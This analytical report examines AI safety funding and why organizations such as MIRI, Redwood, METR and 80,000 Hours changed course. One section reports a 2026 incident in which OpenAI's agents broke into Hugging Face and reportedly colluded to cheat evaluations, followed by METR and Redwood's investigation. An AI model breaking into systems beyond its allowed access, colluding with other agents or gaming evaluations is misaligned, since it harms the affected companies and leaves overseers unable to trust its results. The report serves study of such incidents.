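- $130,000 for a system to alert volunteers and record their skills
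- $100,000 in cash that it could spend within 24 hours
- $45,000 for three drills

These four items total $425,000, about 0.12% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Large funders could easily have paid for them, so the lack of funding suggests they doubted the plan or the team, or didn't consider the work a priority. The plan also had a practical weakness, because volunteers can do little about an AI company's internal models without the company's cooperation.

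Sur and Sempere gave a reason fairly closely related to takeoff speed. They expected more capable AI to make dangers more frequent over the next few years, so people would have to notice and respond to them faster. But Sempere was first attracted to the idea because a reserve team is useful without a precise forecast of AI, and even if the next catastrophe has nothing to do with AI. He called it "a bet on variance". Sentinel is therefore better evidence of uncertainty about the future than of a belief in fast takeoff.

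Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, has much more money behind it. According to the staff profile *Claire Zabel*, the team looks for new initiatives that would be especially useful if transformative AI came soon, then carries them out. Zabel ran the funder's training and fieldbuilding grants from 2018 to 2024, and such grants mostly take years to produce results. According to the profiles *Max Daniel* and *Moritz von Knebel*, the team also includes Daniel, a senior programme officer who joined the funder in 2022, and von Knebel, a chief of staff who arrived in May 2026. It may have other members. The profiles and the funder's September post don't link the team to any particular grant, so its share of the $1 billion for 2026 is unknown.

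Zabel's team complements the funder's other AI teams, which hedge across timelines. It exists to find projects that will probably come to nothing but are worth funding because they would do so much good if transformative AI arrived soon. Suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2029. One project does 50 units of good whenever AI arrives. Another does 200 units if AI arrives by 2029 and nothing otherwise, so it does 60 units on average. A grantmaker looking for work that is useful in many futures could easily pass over the second project, which is better on average.

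The team's existence shows that Coefficient Giving took short timelines seriously before Berger's letter of March 2026. It doesn't show that the organization as a whole had come to expect them, since someone can support such a team while thinking early arrival is unlikely. The team's name and stated purpose also concern when AI arrives, not how long takeoff will last. Its job is to prepare projects in advance, and nobody at Coefficient Giving has described it as being on call for emergencies.

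### The Hugging Face incident

The field's capacity for rapid response was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits (Albergotti, *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, 2026).

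Their report covered the agents' activity between 26 June and 13 July and came out in the last week of August, about six weeks after that period ended. That is quick for a careful investigation inside a private company, but six weeks is more than a third of a four-month takeoff.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read closely in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, more than Sentinel spends in a year, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They seem to have relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and admitted that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. They took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their policy.

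Philanthropists had paid for part of this response before the incident. Open Philanthropy helped Redwood get started, and the $36 million grant of November 2025 came eight months before the break-in. Berger told Smith that organizations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. Redwood mainly does research, but a group that already has funding can lend out its chief scientist without first applying for a grant.

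This weakens the argument that funding so few emergency teams shows the field neglected emergencies. A donor who expects a sudden takeoff could reasonably prefer large general grants to expert groups over a small emergency fund, because the experts do useful work in the meantime and already know the subject when an emergency starts. But a donor who expects a slow takeoff would make the same grants. Coefficient Giving said it made Redwood's next grant, of more than $70 million, to let Redwood scale up its work, though the announcement also mentioned Greenblatt's part in the investigation.

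Within a few months, companies offered money or computing for research on such failures. In September the data company Mercor announced $5 million for safety research, with escapes from test environments among its topics. In October Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The offers may have been a response to the summer's incidents, but their timing doesn't establish that. Both were for research rather than rapid-response capacity.

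Three investigators were enough for one incident at one company. In a fast takeoff, several companies could have incidents in the same month and want the same few people. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic should learn of problems there sooner, but METR presumably has fewer people free to go elsewhere. OpenAI also decided whom to invite in July. Kulveit and Leech's plan called for a reserve of people who had practised together and a set threshold for calling them up. In late 2025, Sentinel was still looking for funding for something similar.

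## Which organizations changed course, and what reasons did they give?

In 2022, METR was a small team inside another nonprofit, and Redwood Research was trying to train a language model that would never describe an injury. Neither would have been an obvious choice then to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Both have since changed a lot, as have several other organizations in the field, and most have publicly explained why.

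### MIRI: from research to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a programme of engineering-heavy research, mostly unpublished, to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than standard machine learning.

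In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He added that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be".

That reason combines a timeline with a judgment about research. If AGI is 20 years away, a programme that needs 30 more years should stop, but one that needs 10 could continue. Soares gave no date for AGI and didn't say that his estimate had changed, but he did describe disappointing results, so those are the better-supported reason. Lack of money was not the cause, since Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million that year.

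MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020. Some of the researchers left, while others tried to rescue the old programme or explored new ideas. MIRI's yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy update at the start of 2024. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to have an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project.

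Bourgon listed three developments behind the decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had reacted more reasonably to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had also begun to discuss the danger openly.

The first reason relates to timelines, but Bourgon wrote that MIRI "already had short timelines" and that the new models only made some staff more pessimistic. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52. MIRI published no earlier poll, so these figures can't be used to tell whether its timelines had shortened.

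The order of events broadly supports Bourgon's emphasis on public opinion. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February 2023, and in March he published an article in *TIME* that was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon cited the reception of both as a reason to do more. MIRI began its public campaign before it had much evidence that campaigning would work, then expanded it because of the response.

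MIRI kept expanding its policy work despite the setbacks of 2024, which suggests that political openness was not its only reason for turning away from research. Bourgon had already argued that even unreceptive policymakers might set precedents that would be useful after a serious accident. He thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. MIRI's loss of faith in technical research therefore seems to have mattered more than its hopes for politics.

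Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with that reasoning in a footnote to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from new regulation over the next one to three years. A reader of the update thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and argued that conceptual breakthroughs such as Einstein's can come suddenly after decades of confusion. The reader and Bourgon could agree on the date of AGI and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on whether slow progress so far is a good guide to the next ten years.

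*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that the new programme's technical governance team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. By December 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares (MIRI, 2025). MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 peak, but little in-house alignment research remained.

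MIRI chose its new direction in 2023 but could not afford to pursue it at full speed until 2026. It had been unsure whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because it did not know how many of its old donors would pay for campaigning. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million. Together with the December fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made it much more confident about hiring.

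### Redwood's failed experiments

Redwood Research started in 2021. That October it had ten staff and wanted to grow into a large laboratory for applied alignment work. Its first big project used adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. The goal was a model that, as far as the researchers could tell, never wrote a passage in which someone got hurt. In September 2022 the staff reported that they had fallen well short, because the model still failed on prompts they had picked at random.

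Redwood also put much of its effort into interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output. It temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to help, then began moving away from that work too. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 assessment, about ten people left through layoffs and resignations, and the research team shrank from a peak of 15 people to 10.

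The assessment's anonymous writers, who include two technical safety researchers, thought the first failure was predictable. Hundreds of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences, and even the best image classifiers still mislabelled more than half of the pictures that had been altered almost invisibly. The writers blamed the disruption on a shortage of senior machine learning researchers, but they credited Redwood for dropping work that wasn't succeeding. They also warned against assuming that they were unbiased.

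Both accounts attribute the change to research results. A team that sees its model fail on random prompts has grounds to stop whether it expects AGI in 2030 or 2070. Cotra had moved her forecast for transformative AI to an earlier date only a month before Redwood's admission, but the admission doesn't mention timelines.

Redwood next worked on AI control. After finishing their first paper on it, its leaders seriously considered closing the organization and joining AI companies, because they thought they could best get their methods adopted there. They decided to stay independent. If they had left, an outside observer would have counted another move into the companies, but the immediate reason would have been that they needed a company to apply their research result.

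### How ARC Evals became METR

METR started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano had founded the year before. It tested whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself. The researchers gave the model a goal and tools, such as a browser and the ability to run code, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. They carried out safe actions and simulated the others, for example by intercepting the model's emails and replying as the recipient.

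According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it was separating from the Alignment Research Center, and it renamed itself METR on 4 December. It said it was separating because its incubation period was ending. ARC Evals had already described itself as "largely siloed" from the center's other work, so the separation changed its legal status more than its research.

Concern about speed did shape the team's work. Before separating from ARC, ARC Evals wrote that, given how quickly things could play out, it wasn't good enough to wait and see whether AI was dangerous. The team, now called METR, still writes that events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. This is close to a takeoff-speed argument, but because the team made it both before and after the separation, it can't explain the separation's timing.

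Interest in recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) may explain METR's recent growth. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, to be spent partly on tracking recursive self-improvement. It had already said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was investing heavily in hiring. METR now lists 27 technical staff, including Greenblatt, who moved there from Redwood, and Cotra. One METR researcher, however, left for OpenAI to model recursive self-improvement and find out whether it is imminent.

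### Two announcements in March 2025

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. Its first reason, given in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". It also saw a chance to influence AGI before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms.

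The organization stopped most new research on careers unrelated to AI, raised its bar for listing such jobs, and cut back on building the wider effective altruism movement. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a nearly finished general career guide, which already had a publisher. It planned to expand its writing and headhunting but published no staff numbers.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the ranking can't explain a change nine years later. The organization told a critic that the decision was less of a break with the past than it looked. The expected date of AGI had changed, which makes timelines a believable reason. 80,000 Hours also expected events to "move faster in the coming years" and listed explosive progress among the subjects its readers might work on, but it never cited the length of takeoff as a reason to change course. Its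 strategy would make just as much sense if AGI arrived in 2030 and twenty years of gradual change followed.

Forethought announced itself as a new research group in the same month. Davidson, the philosopher Will MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar had begun the project in mid-2024, using the old Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research to start operations. The founders thought AI would probably be doing most AI research within two to eight years, which might greatly speed up technological progress. Forethought said it would focus more than many existing groups on "explosive growth and short timelines".

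That reason concerns takeoff as well as dates, and the group's first major paper developed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. This would hold even if AI doesn't improve its own software in a feedback loop, companies stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly. The case for the new programme therefore depends only on AI greatly speeding up technological progress by doing research, not on a software intelligence explosion.

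Forethought is the clearest example of people organizing their work around takeoff speed, but it is very small. When it launched, it planned to stay small and wasn't actively hiring. Two wealthy donors had funded its work until about March 2026. By its *2025 Fundraiser*, it was in the middle of a hiring round and wanted $3.9 million more, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

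### Two research homes that disappeared

Forethought named Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team as models for its work. Neither still existed in its old form when Forethought launched.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study the risk of human extinction from AI. The institute described its troubles as administrative. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

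The institute shrank because the university department that employed its researchers had stopped letting it hire, and money from donors who valued its work could not change that. Its staff numbers are therefore not evidence that interest in long-term AI strategy was falling. AI forecasts would have suggested that the institute would grow, since the freeze began in the year Cotra published the biological anchors report and the closure came when ChatGPT had made the institute's subject famous.

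Davidson, Joe Carlsmith and others had written reports on AI timelines and related questions as part of a team at Open Philanthropy. Forethought told a reader of its launch announcement that this team had apparently merged into one researching priorities for catastrophic risks. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith left the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, during 2025. In its March 2026 letter, Berger described them as some of its longest-serving staff focused on big-picture AI strategy.

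Davidson went to Forethought. Carlsmith, a former senior adviser, went to Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*. Karnofsky was already there. Cotra contributed to the funder's strategy for AI giving in 2025, then went to METR to assess the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. The funder therefore had Cotra's advice for at least part of 2025, when its technical grants more than tripled, but not when it made its much larger commitments in 2026.

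Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that such researchers could now work at outside organizations, naming Forethought and METR. He did not say why each of them had left. He wrote that the funder increasingly needed people who could turn this outside research into a grantmaking plan. His example was a theoretical paper on how to use AI labour for safety work, which is far from a funding plan.

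Suppose a paper shows convincingly that, once AI can do most research, safety groups should spend most of their money on AI labour instead of salaries. A grantmaker would still have to decide which groups should get that money, how much to hold back, and what event should release it. The grantmaker would also have to judge whether AI companies will sell enough computing power during a takeoff, when the companies' own researchers want it. A better forecast alone would not be enough to answer these questions.

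Berger called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority" for 2026. Coefficient Giving can still read the same papers when Forethought publishes them, so the departures don't mean that it stopped caring about forecasts. But an in-house analyst has more reason than an outside organization to ask a grantmaker what a forecast implies for a particular grant.

### The reasons compared

For each change, the table gives the reason the organization stated or the one its account best supports. Two changes don't help test the effect of forecasts, money or politics because they fit none of the relevant categories.

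| Organization | Date | Change of programme | Main stated reason | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2020–21 | From its 2017 research programme to a search for alternatives | Research results, with timelines in support | Some researchers left |
| MIRI | 2023 | From alignment research to policy and communications | Policy opening, after poor research results | About seven communications staff by late 2025, plus a governance team |
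| Redwood Research | 2022–23 | Away from adversarial training, then from interpretability | Research results | 15 researchers at peak, then 10 |
| METR | 2023 | From a team at the Alignment Research Center to an independent nonprofit | None of these (end of incubation) | From a small team to 27 technical staff by 2026 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2024 | Closed | Institutional trouble | All remaining posts ended |
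| Forethought | 2024–25 | From global priorities research to the intelligence explosion | Takeoff speed and timelines | Small at launch, hiring later in 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | From many causes to AGI | Timelines | Planned growth, no figures |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Strategy researchers moved to other organizations | None of these (no reason given) | Three senior departures |

Of the seven organizations, only Forethought gave takeoff speed itself as a reason for its new programme. METR used a similar argument to justify its existence, but not to explain its separation. None of the seven named money as the main reason for changing direction, although money clearly affected how fast MIRI could hire.

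Organizations seldom admit to changing course for money, so the absence of that reason from the table proves little by itself. MIRI's stated reasons are more convincing because its change put its income at risk. It gave up research that Open Philanthropy was funding generously and began a campaign that its old donors might not want to fund. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that a narrower focus could lose it part of its audience, which might even reduce its influence on AI. An organization that mainly wanted to please its readers would have had little reason to take that risk, though some funders may have welcomed the change.

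Davidson had published the takeoff model in 2023, a year before Forethought began, so the belief came before the change. The founders set up the new organization around views they already held. This shows that people who expected a fast takeoff acted on that expectation, but it isn't evidence that anyone at the old foundation had changed their mind.

80,000 Hours had also changed its expectations before it acted, if its account of the previous five years is accurate, but it published no forecast in 2020 that would confirm this. It announced its decision shortly before *AI 2027* appeared, so that scenario can't have been the cause. A few months later, several forecasters pushed their dates back, but 80,000 Hours did not say that it would reconsider. It had warned in March that it would need strong reasons to change its approach again, and it intended to decide in advance what evidence would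 show that the new strategy was failing. That is reasonable, because it can't retrain its staff each time a forecast moves by two years, but it also means that its programme can follow large changes in expectations without responding to most smaller ones.

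## What kept allocations in place, and what else could explain the changes?

Like 80,000 Hours, funders can't change course each time a forecast moves, partly because they have already promised some of their money. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that in January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 over five years for the Berkeley center to expand its research and student training. That committed about $2.4 million a year until early 2026. Before then, Cotra had brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Davidson had published a model of takeoff speed.

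### Promises that outlast forecasts

The public database records the whole Berkeley grant under 2021, so it shows $12 million that year and nothing new for the next four, even if the center spent the same amount every year. In a comparison of funding before and after Cotra shortened her timelines in August 2022, this would look like a steep cut, although no cut took place. Good Ventures also updated the amount in April 2024, so the figure under 2021 may differ from what the funder agreed to that year.

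Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists the center's first grant, in August 2016, as $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. The renewal more than doubled the yearly amount. It came soon after the biological anchors report put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. On that timeline, it was easy to justify funding students who would finish their doctorates in the mid-2020s.

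The longer a funder's grants last, the more slowly it can change direction. Suppose it gives $50 million a year, all through five-year grants with evenly spaced starting dates. Each year $10 million of that support expires, so the funder can redirect only 20% of its budget without breaking existing commitments. With two-year grants it could redirect half. Growth also gives the funder more room to change. If its budget doubled to $100 million under five-year grants, it could allocate the expiring $10 million and the $50 million of new money, or 60% of the total.

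Long grants could therefore have held back a change of direction in 2022 and 2023, when little new money was coming in. By 2025 they hardly mattered, because Berkeley's $2.4 million was less than 1% of what the funder committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

### Too few people to give the money away

Staffing was a more serious constraint. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its programme staff only doubled, and in 2024 it failed to find a senior outsider to run technical safety. Berger blamed a careful and intense hiring process. Until January 2024, the four most senior people working on catastrophic risks had all been there for at least five years, three of them for at least eight. Berger almost missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, who went on to manage the whole portfolio. He would not have known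 that Lempel was thinking of moving if Muehlhauser had not mentioned it.

The organization was also slow on subjects unrelated to AI. It identified lead poisoning as a possible area to fund in 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but didn't start work in earnest for another two and a half years. In March 2023 it was about to advertise for someone to run the work, but decided to wait for the review of how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. Berger thought each decision looked reasonable at the time, but called the overall result a "painfully long delay". A funder that took four years to act on lead poisoning would probably also be slow to act on a disputed forecast.

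In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is right, $1 billion a year in grants comes to $17 million to $33 million per person. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving's governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding turned down or left in a queue because nobody had time to assess them.

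Pay makes the shortage harder to fix. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March letter that some people it tries to recruit think they would do about as much good in safety work at a large AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. A 2026 Coefficient Giving advertisement for grantmakers offered $151,800 to $189,000. Berger ruled out matching the companies' pay but was considering higher salaries.

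Some readers doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's headcounts to about 1,400 full-time-equivalent staff across the field and divided by 50 grantmakers to get 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten staff, each grantmaker covers about three organizations, and many grants are renewals that need little review. Another reader thought this load was light compared with space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages, and suggested using part-time outside reviewers.

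A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the number of people already in the field is the wrong comparison, since much of the job is bringing in people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. This answers the numerical objection, but it does not settle Abramovitch's other question of whether talented grantmakers would do more good by running projects themselves.

Part of the shortage came from the funder's own standards. When a reader asked why it didn't investigate grants less thoroughly, Hazell answered in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already investigating them less thoroughly than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's faster approvals are consistent with that answer. Less thorough investigation lets the same number of staff grant more money, but it also leads to more bad grants.

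### Founding new groups

The debate about staffing took place under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser (2026), the head of the governance team. His team could make grants by answering applications, by renewing and enlarging existing grants, or by finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping to start an organization to fill it. As its timelines shortened, the team moved toward starting organizations, because many gaps had attracted no good applications. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two, so the team closed its call for proposals, though Muehlhauser would have preferred enough staff to do both.

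This is one of the few cases in which a senior grantmaker linked a change in the kind of grants to a change in expectations. Inertia would have discouraged the change, since renewals are easiest for a short-staffed team. Muehlhauser began the post by noting that many employees of leading AI companies expected the full automation of AI research within a year or two, followed by the rapid automation of thousands of other tasks. That describes a takeoff, but he gave only timelines as the reason for the change.

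It is less clear whether starting organizations suits short timelines. A new group needs a founder, staff and some months of learning before it is useful, while Forethought's argument for acting on short timelines depends on experienced people who can start at once. Berger expected the new organizations to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. The funder was also moving toward more active grantmaking in causes unrelated to AI, so shorter timelines probably strengthened an existing preference.

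Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to Muehlhauser's claim that each unfilled post usually left millions of dollars in an account for another year. He thought Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, the MATS programme and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, sometimes including Alexander, to study applications for a month or two and then give away millions. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

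Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organization might still be short of money:

- it wants other donors, whose money is harder to get
- it could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar
- it received a grant recently, and nobody has time to look at it again so soon
- it is waiting in the queue for renewal

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of staff. The first is the grantee's own choice, and the second is a judgment about value that hiring more people would not change. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was, so the staffing problem could have been severe or mild. Another reader pointed out that almost all of the five organizations had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the previous year. METR later reported $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August, so Alexander was probably right that at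 least one of the five could use much more money.

Muehlhauser also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and starting organizations, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary assessors seldom do, so both funders may be right about their own work. But this doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't have hired temporary assessors for its applications while permanent staff looked for founders. Part of its problem was a lack of experienced managers. Muehlhauser said it could take on only so many people early in their careers before it needed more managers with experience.

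### What the donors did not want to fund

Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recommend grants, and the donors decide. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a few areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It also stopped entering new causes by default. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

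Good Ventures did not list the areas. In the discussion under Berger's post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a reader named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Berger confirmed that Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on digital minds. Moskovitz wrote there that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital", and that he could not escape responsibility for what grantees did. He felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

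The direct effect on AI safety was small. Cutting the full 10% from every part of Good Ventures' wider AI work would have removed less than $17 million of the $168 million for 2024. But the loss was serious for some grantees. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a commenter gave a speculative estimate that the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for work on digital sentience. Others reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone, Habryka's organization.

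The donors' reluctance also affected policy work on the political right. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser acknowledged in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said that his team recommended such work to other donors, and that the constraint was a lack of good proposals, not money. Habryka answered that founders who expect the largest donor to refuse them have less reason to start such groups. If so, the donors' preferences partly explain the lack of proposals, and a grant database would not show this effect, because groups that were never started could not apply.

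In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures had loosened these limits and would now consider digital minds, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, and some work on macrostrategy, which covers the largest questions about humanity's future. Neither the limits nor their loosening had a stated connection to timelines or takeoff. Berger called the field's reliance on one funder a "structural risk", and this episode is an example, since a change in two people's willingness to defend certain grants could close an area to funding and reopen it 16 months later.

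### Hedging or inertia

If a portfolio hardly changes while forecasts move, the cause may be inertia, or its managers may have designed it to be stable. Outsiders would have trouble telling Berger's "diversified approach" from inertia.

Hedging and inertia differ in what should happen when probabilities change. Suppose a funder divides its budget between work that matters only if transformative AI comes soon, which has probability p, and work that matters only if it comes late. If x is the share spent on the first kind and returns are logarithmic, as Coefficient Giving assumes by default, the funder wants to maximize

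p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x)

and the best choice is x = p. A funder with $100 million who puts the chance of early arrival at 30% should spend $30 million on it. If the chance rises to 50%, the funder should move $20 million across. So a real hedge moves, though less abruptly than a bet on a single date.

Contracts would slow the move. If the $70 million for the later scenario is in five-year grants with evenly spaced end dates, $14 million expires each year, so shifting $20 million takes about 17 months. If the split were still 30 to 70 after three years, it would be hard to describe as hedging.

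Allocations respond less to changing expectations when some of the work is useful in either scenario. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million pays for training researchers, which the funder values on any timeline, and only the other $40 million pays for work specific to one scenario. The same change in probability then moves $8 million. The funder has a good reason to leave most of the portfolio unchanged, so an analyst has to look at the specialized part.

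The best evidence for distinguishing hedging from inertia would be a written allocation, dated before the decision, that gives the funder's probabilities and the split that follows from them. Renewals would also help, because a hedging funder should let some grants lapse, while an inert one would renew nearly all of them. If the mix of grants changes sharply after new staff arrive, a staff shortage had probably kept it in place.

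The available evidence points to both design and inertia. Coefficient Giving set up its short-timelines team in 2025 and described its other AI teams as hedging, which suggests design. Berger also wrote in 2024 that much of the planning aimed to keep options open, and that he expected to revisit the division between global health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026. That was deliberate, though a review scheduled by date can leave a decision in place for years after the reasons for it have changed. But the cases that Hazell and Muehlhauser describe are inertia, because rejecting proposals that meet the bar or leaving money unspent because a job is unfilled is not hedging.

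### Donors with more money, and the expectation of more donors

Donors' wealth is the most obvious other explanation for the growth in grants, and part of Moskovitz's wealth now depends on AI companies. The stake in Anthropic that he moved to his charity in 2025 was worth roughly $500 million, equal to about 6% of the $7.94 billion in assets that ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists for the foundation in 2024. But if Anthropic's value rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $5 billion.

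The 2024 filing also suggests that a lack of money did not limit spending that year. The foundation took in $1.51 billion and spent $377 million, less than 5% of its assets. That year Open Philanthropy put only $46 million into technical safety, a pace Berger later called too slow. The filing covers only part of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, since Open Philanthropy was already directing more than $750 million a year. Still, a funder with this much in reserve could have doubled its technical grants at any time. The rise in wealth between 2024 and 2025 made larger grants easier to justify, but it can't explain why they began when they did.

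Expected money can change what a donor should do before it arrives. Berger told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a forecast that depended on planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TNW. Depending on share prices, the figure could approach $100 billion or fall far below the forecast. Most of the money will go to causes other than AI safety, but if 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all its listed funders expect to give in 2026.

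Expected growth in funding can change how donors give in ways that look exactly like a response to short timelines. If the field receives $1.8 billion this year and $3.8 billion in 2028, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent in 2028 would do only about 47% as much good as a dollar spent now. A donor who accepts this should give sooner, even if AI forecasts haven't changed. New donors also make it worth building organizations that can use large sums later, which Coefficient Giving says it is doing.

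The dates don't clearly show whether expectations about AI progress or about future money drove the change. In mid-March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By 13 May, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to provide around $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. Between those two statements, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward. Coefficient Giving ranked expected future money as its main reason for giving faster in July, after the plan had changed. But its announcement described money expectations that had shifted over several months, so they too may have changed in the spring.

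More than money probably changed in those weeks. In his March letter, Berger reported that Good Ventures was eager to speed up and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. He doubted whether grantmakers had enough time, a limit that faster approvals then eased.

The donors' wish to give faster may come partly from their views on AI. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that for years AI safety had felt less urgent to her than to the staff who worked on it. No single argument changed her mind. She changed it as she saw evidence of progress accumulate and because she trusted the colleagues closest to it. So some of what looks like an effect of the donors' wealth could be an effect of their expectations about AI. However, Tuna was describing the pace of progress, not the length of takeoff.

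A fall in AI share prices while forecasts stayed the same would be a much better test of whether forecasts or donors' wealth drove funding. If Coefficient Giving then kept its AI grants at $1 billion a year and cut elsewhere, forecasts would be the more likely cause. It paused new commitments in 2022, when its donors' wealth fell.

### More worth funding

The remaining explanation is that there was more good work to fund. Berger's point that better models had made safety experiments more productive fits the shift toward technical grants in 2025, but it explains the changes in 2026 less well. It doesn't explain why support for GiveWell's recommended health charities rose tenfold over the same period, or why the funder committed more to AI in one month than in all of the previous year.

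Funding opportunities had also been improving before 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz compared two rounds he assessed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he found few great projects and could fund all the good ones he saw. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. The fund's rounds grew only from $19.4 million to $24 million, so the money available per application probably fell by more than a third. A donor who kept funding everything above a fixed bar would have had to give much more, even if their expectations about AI takeoff had not changed.

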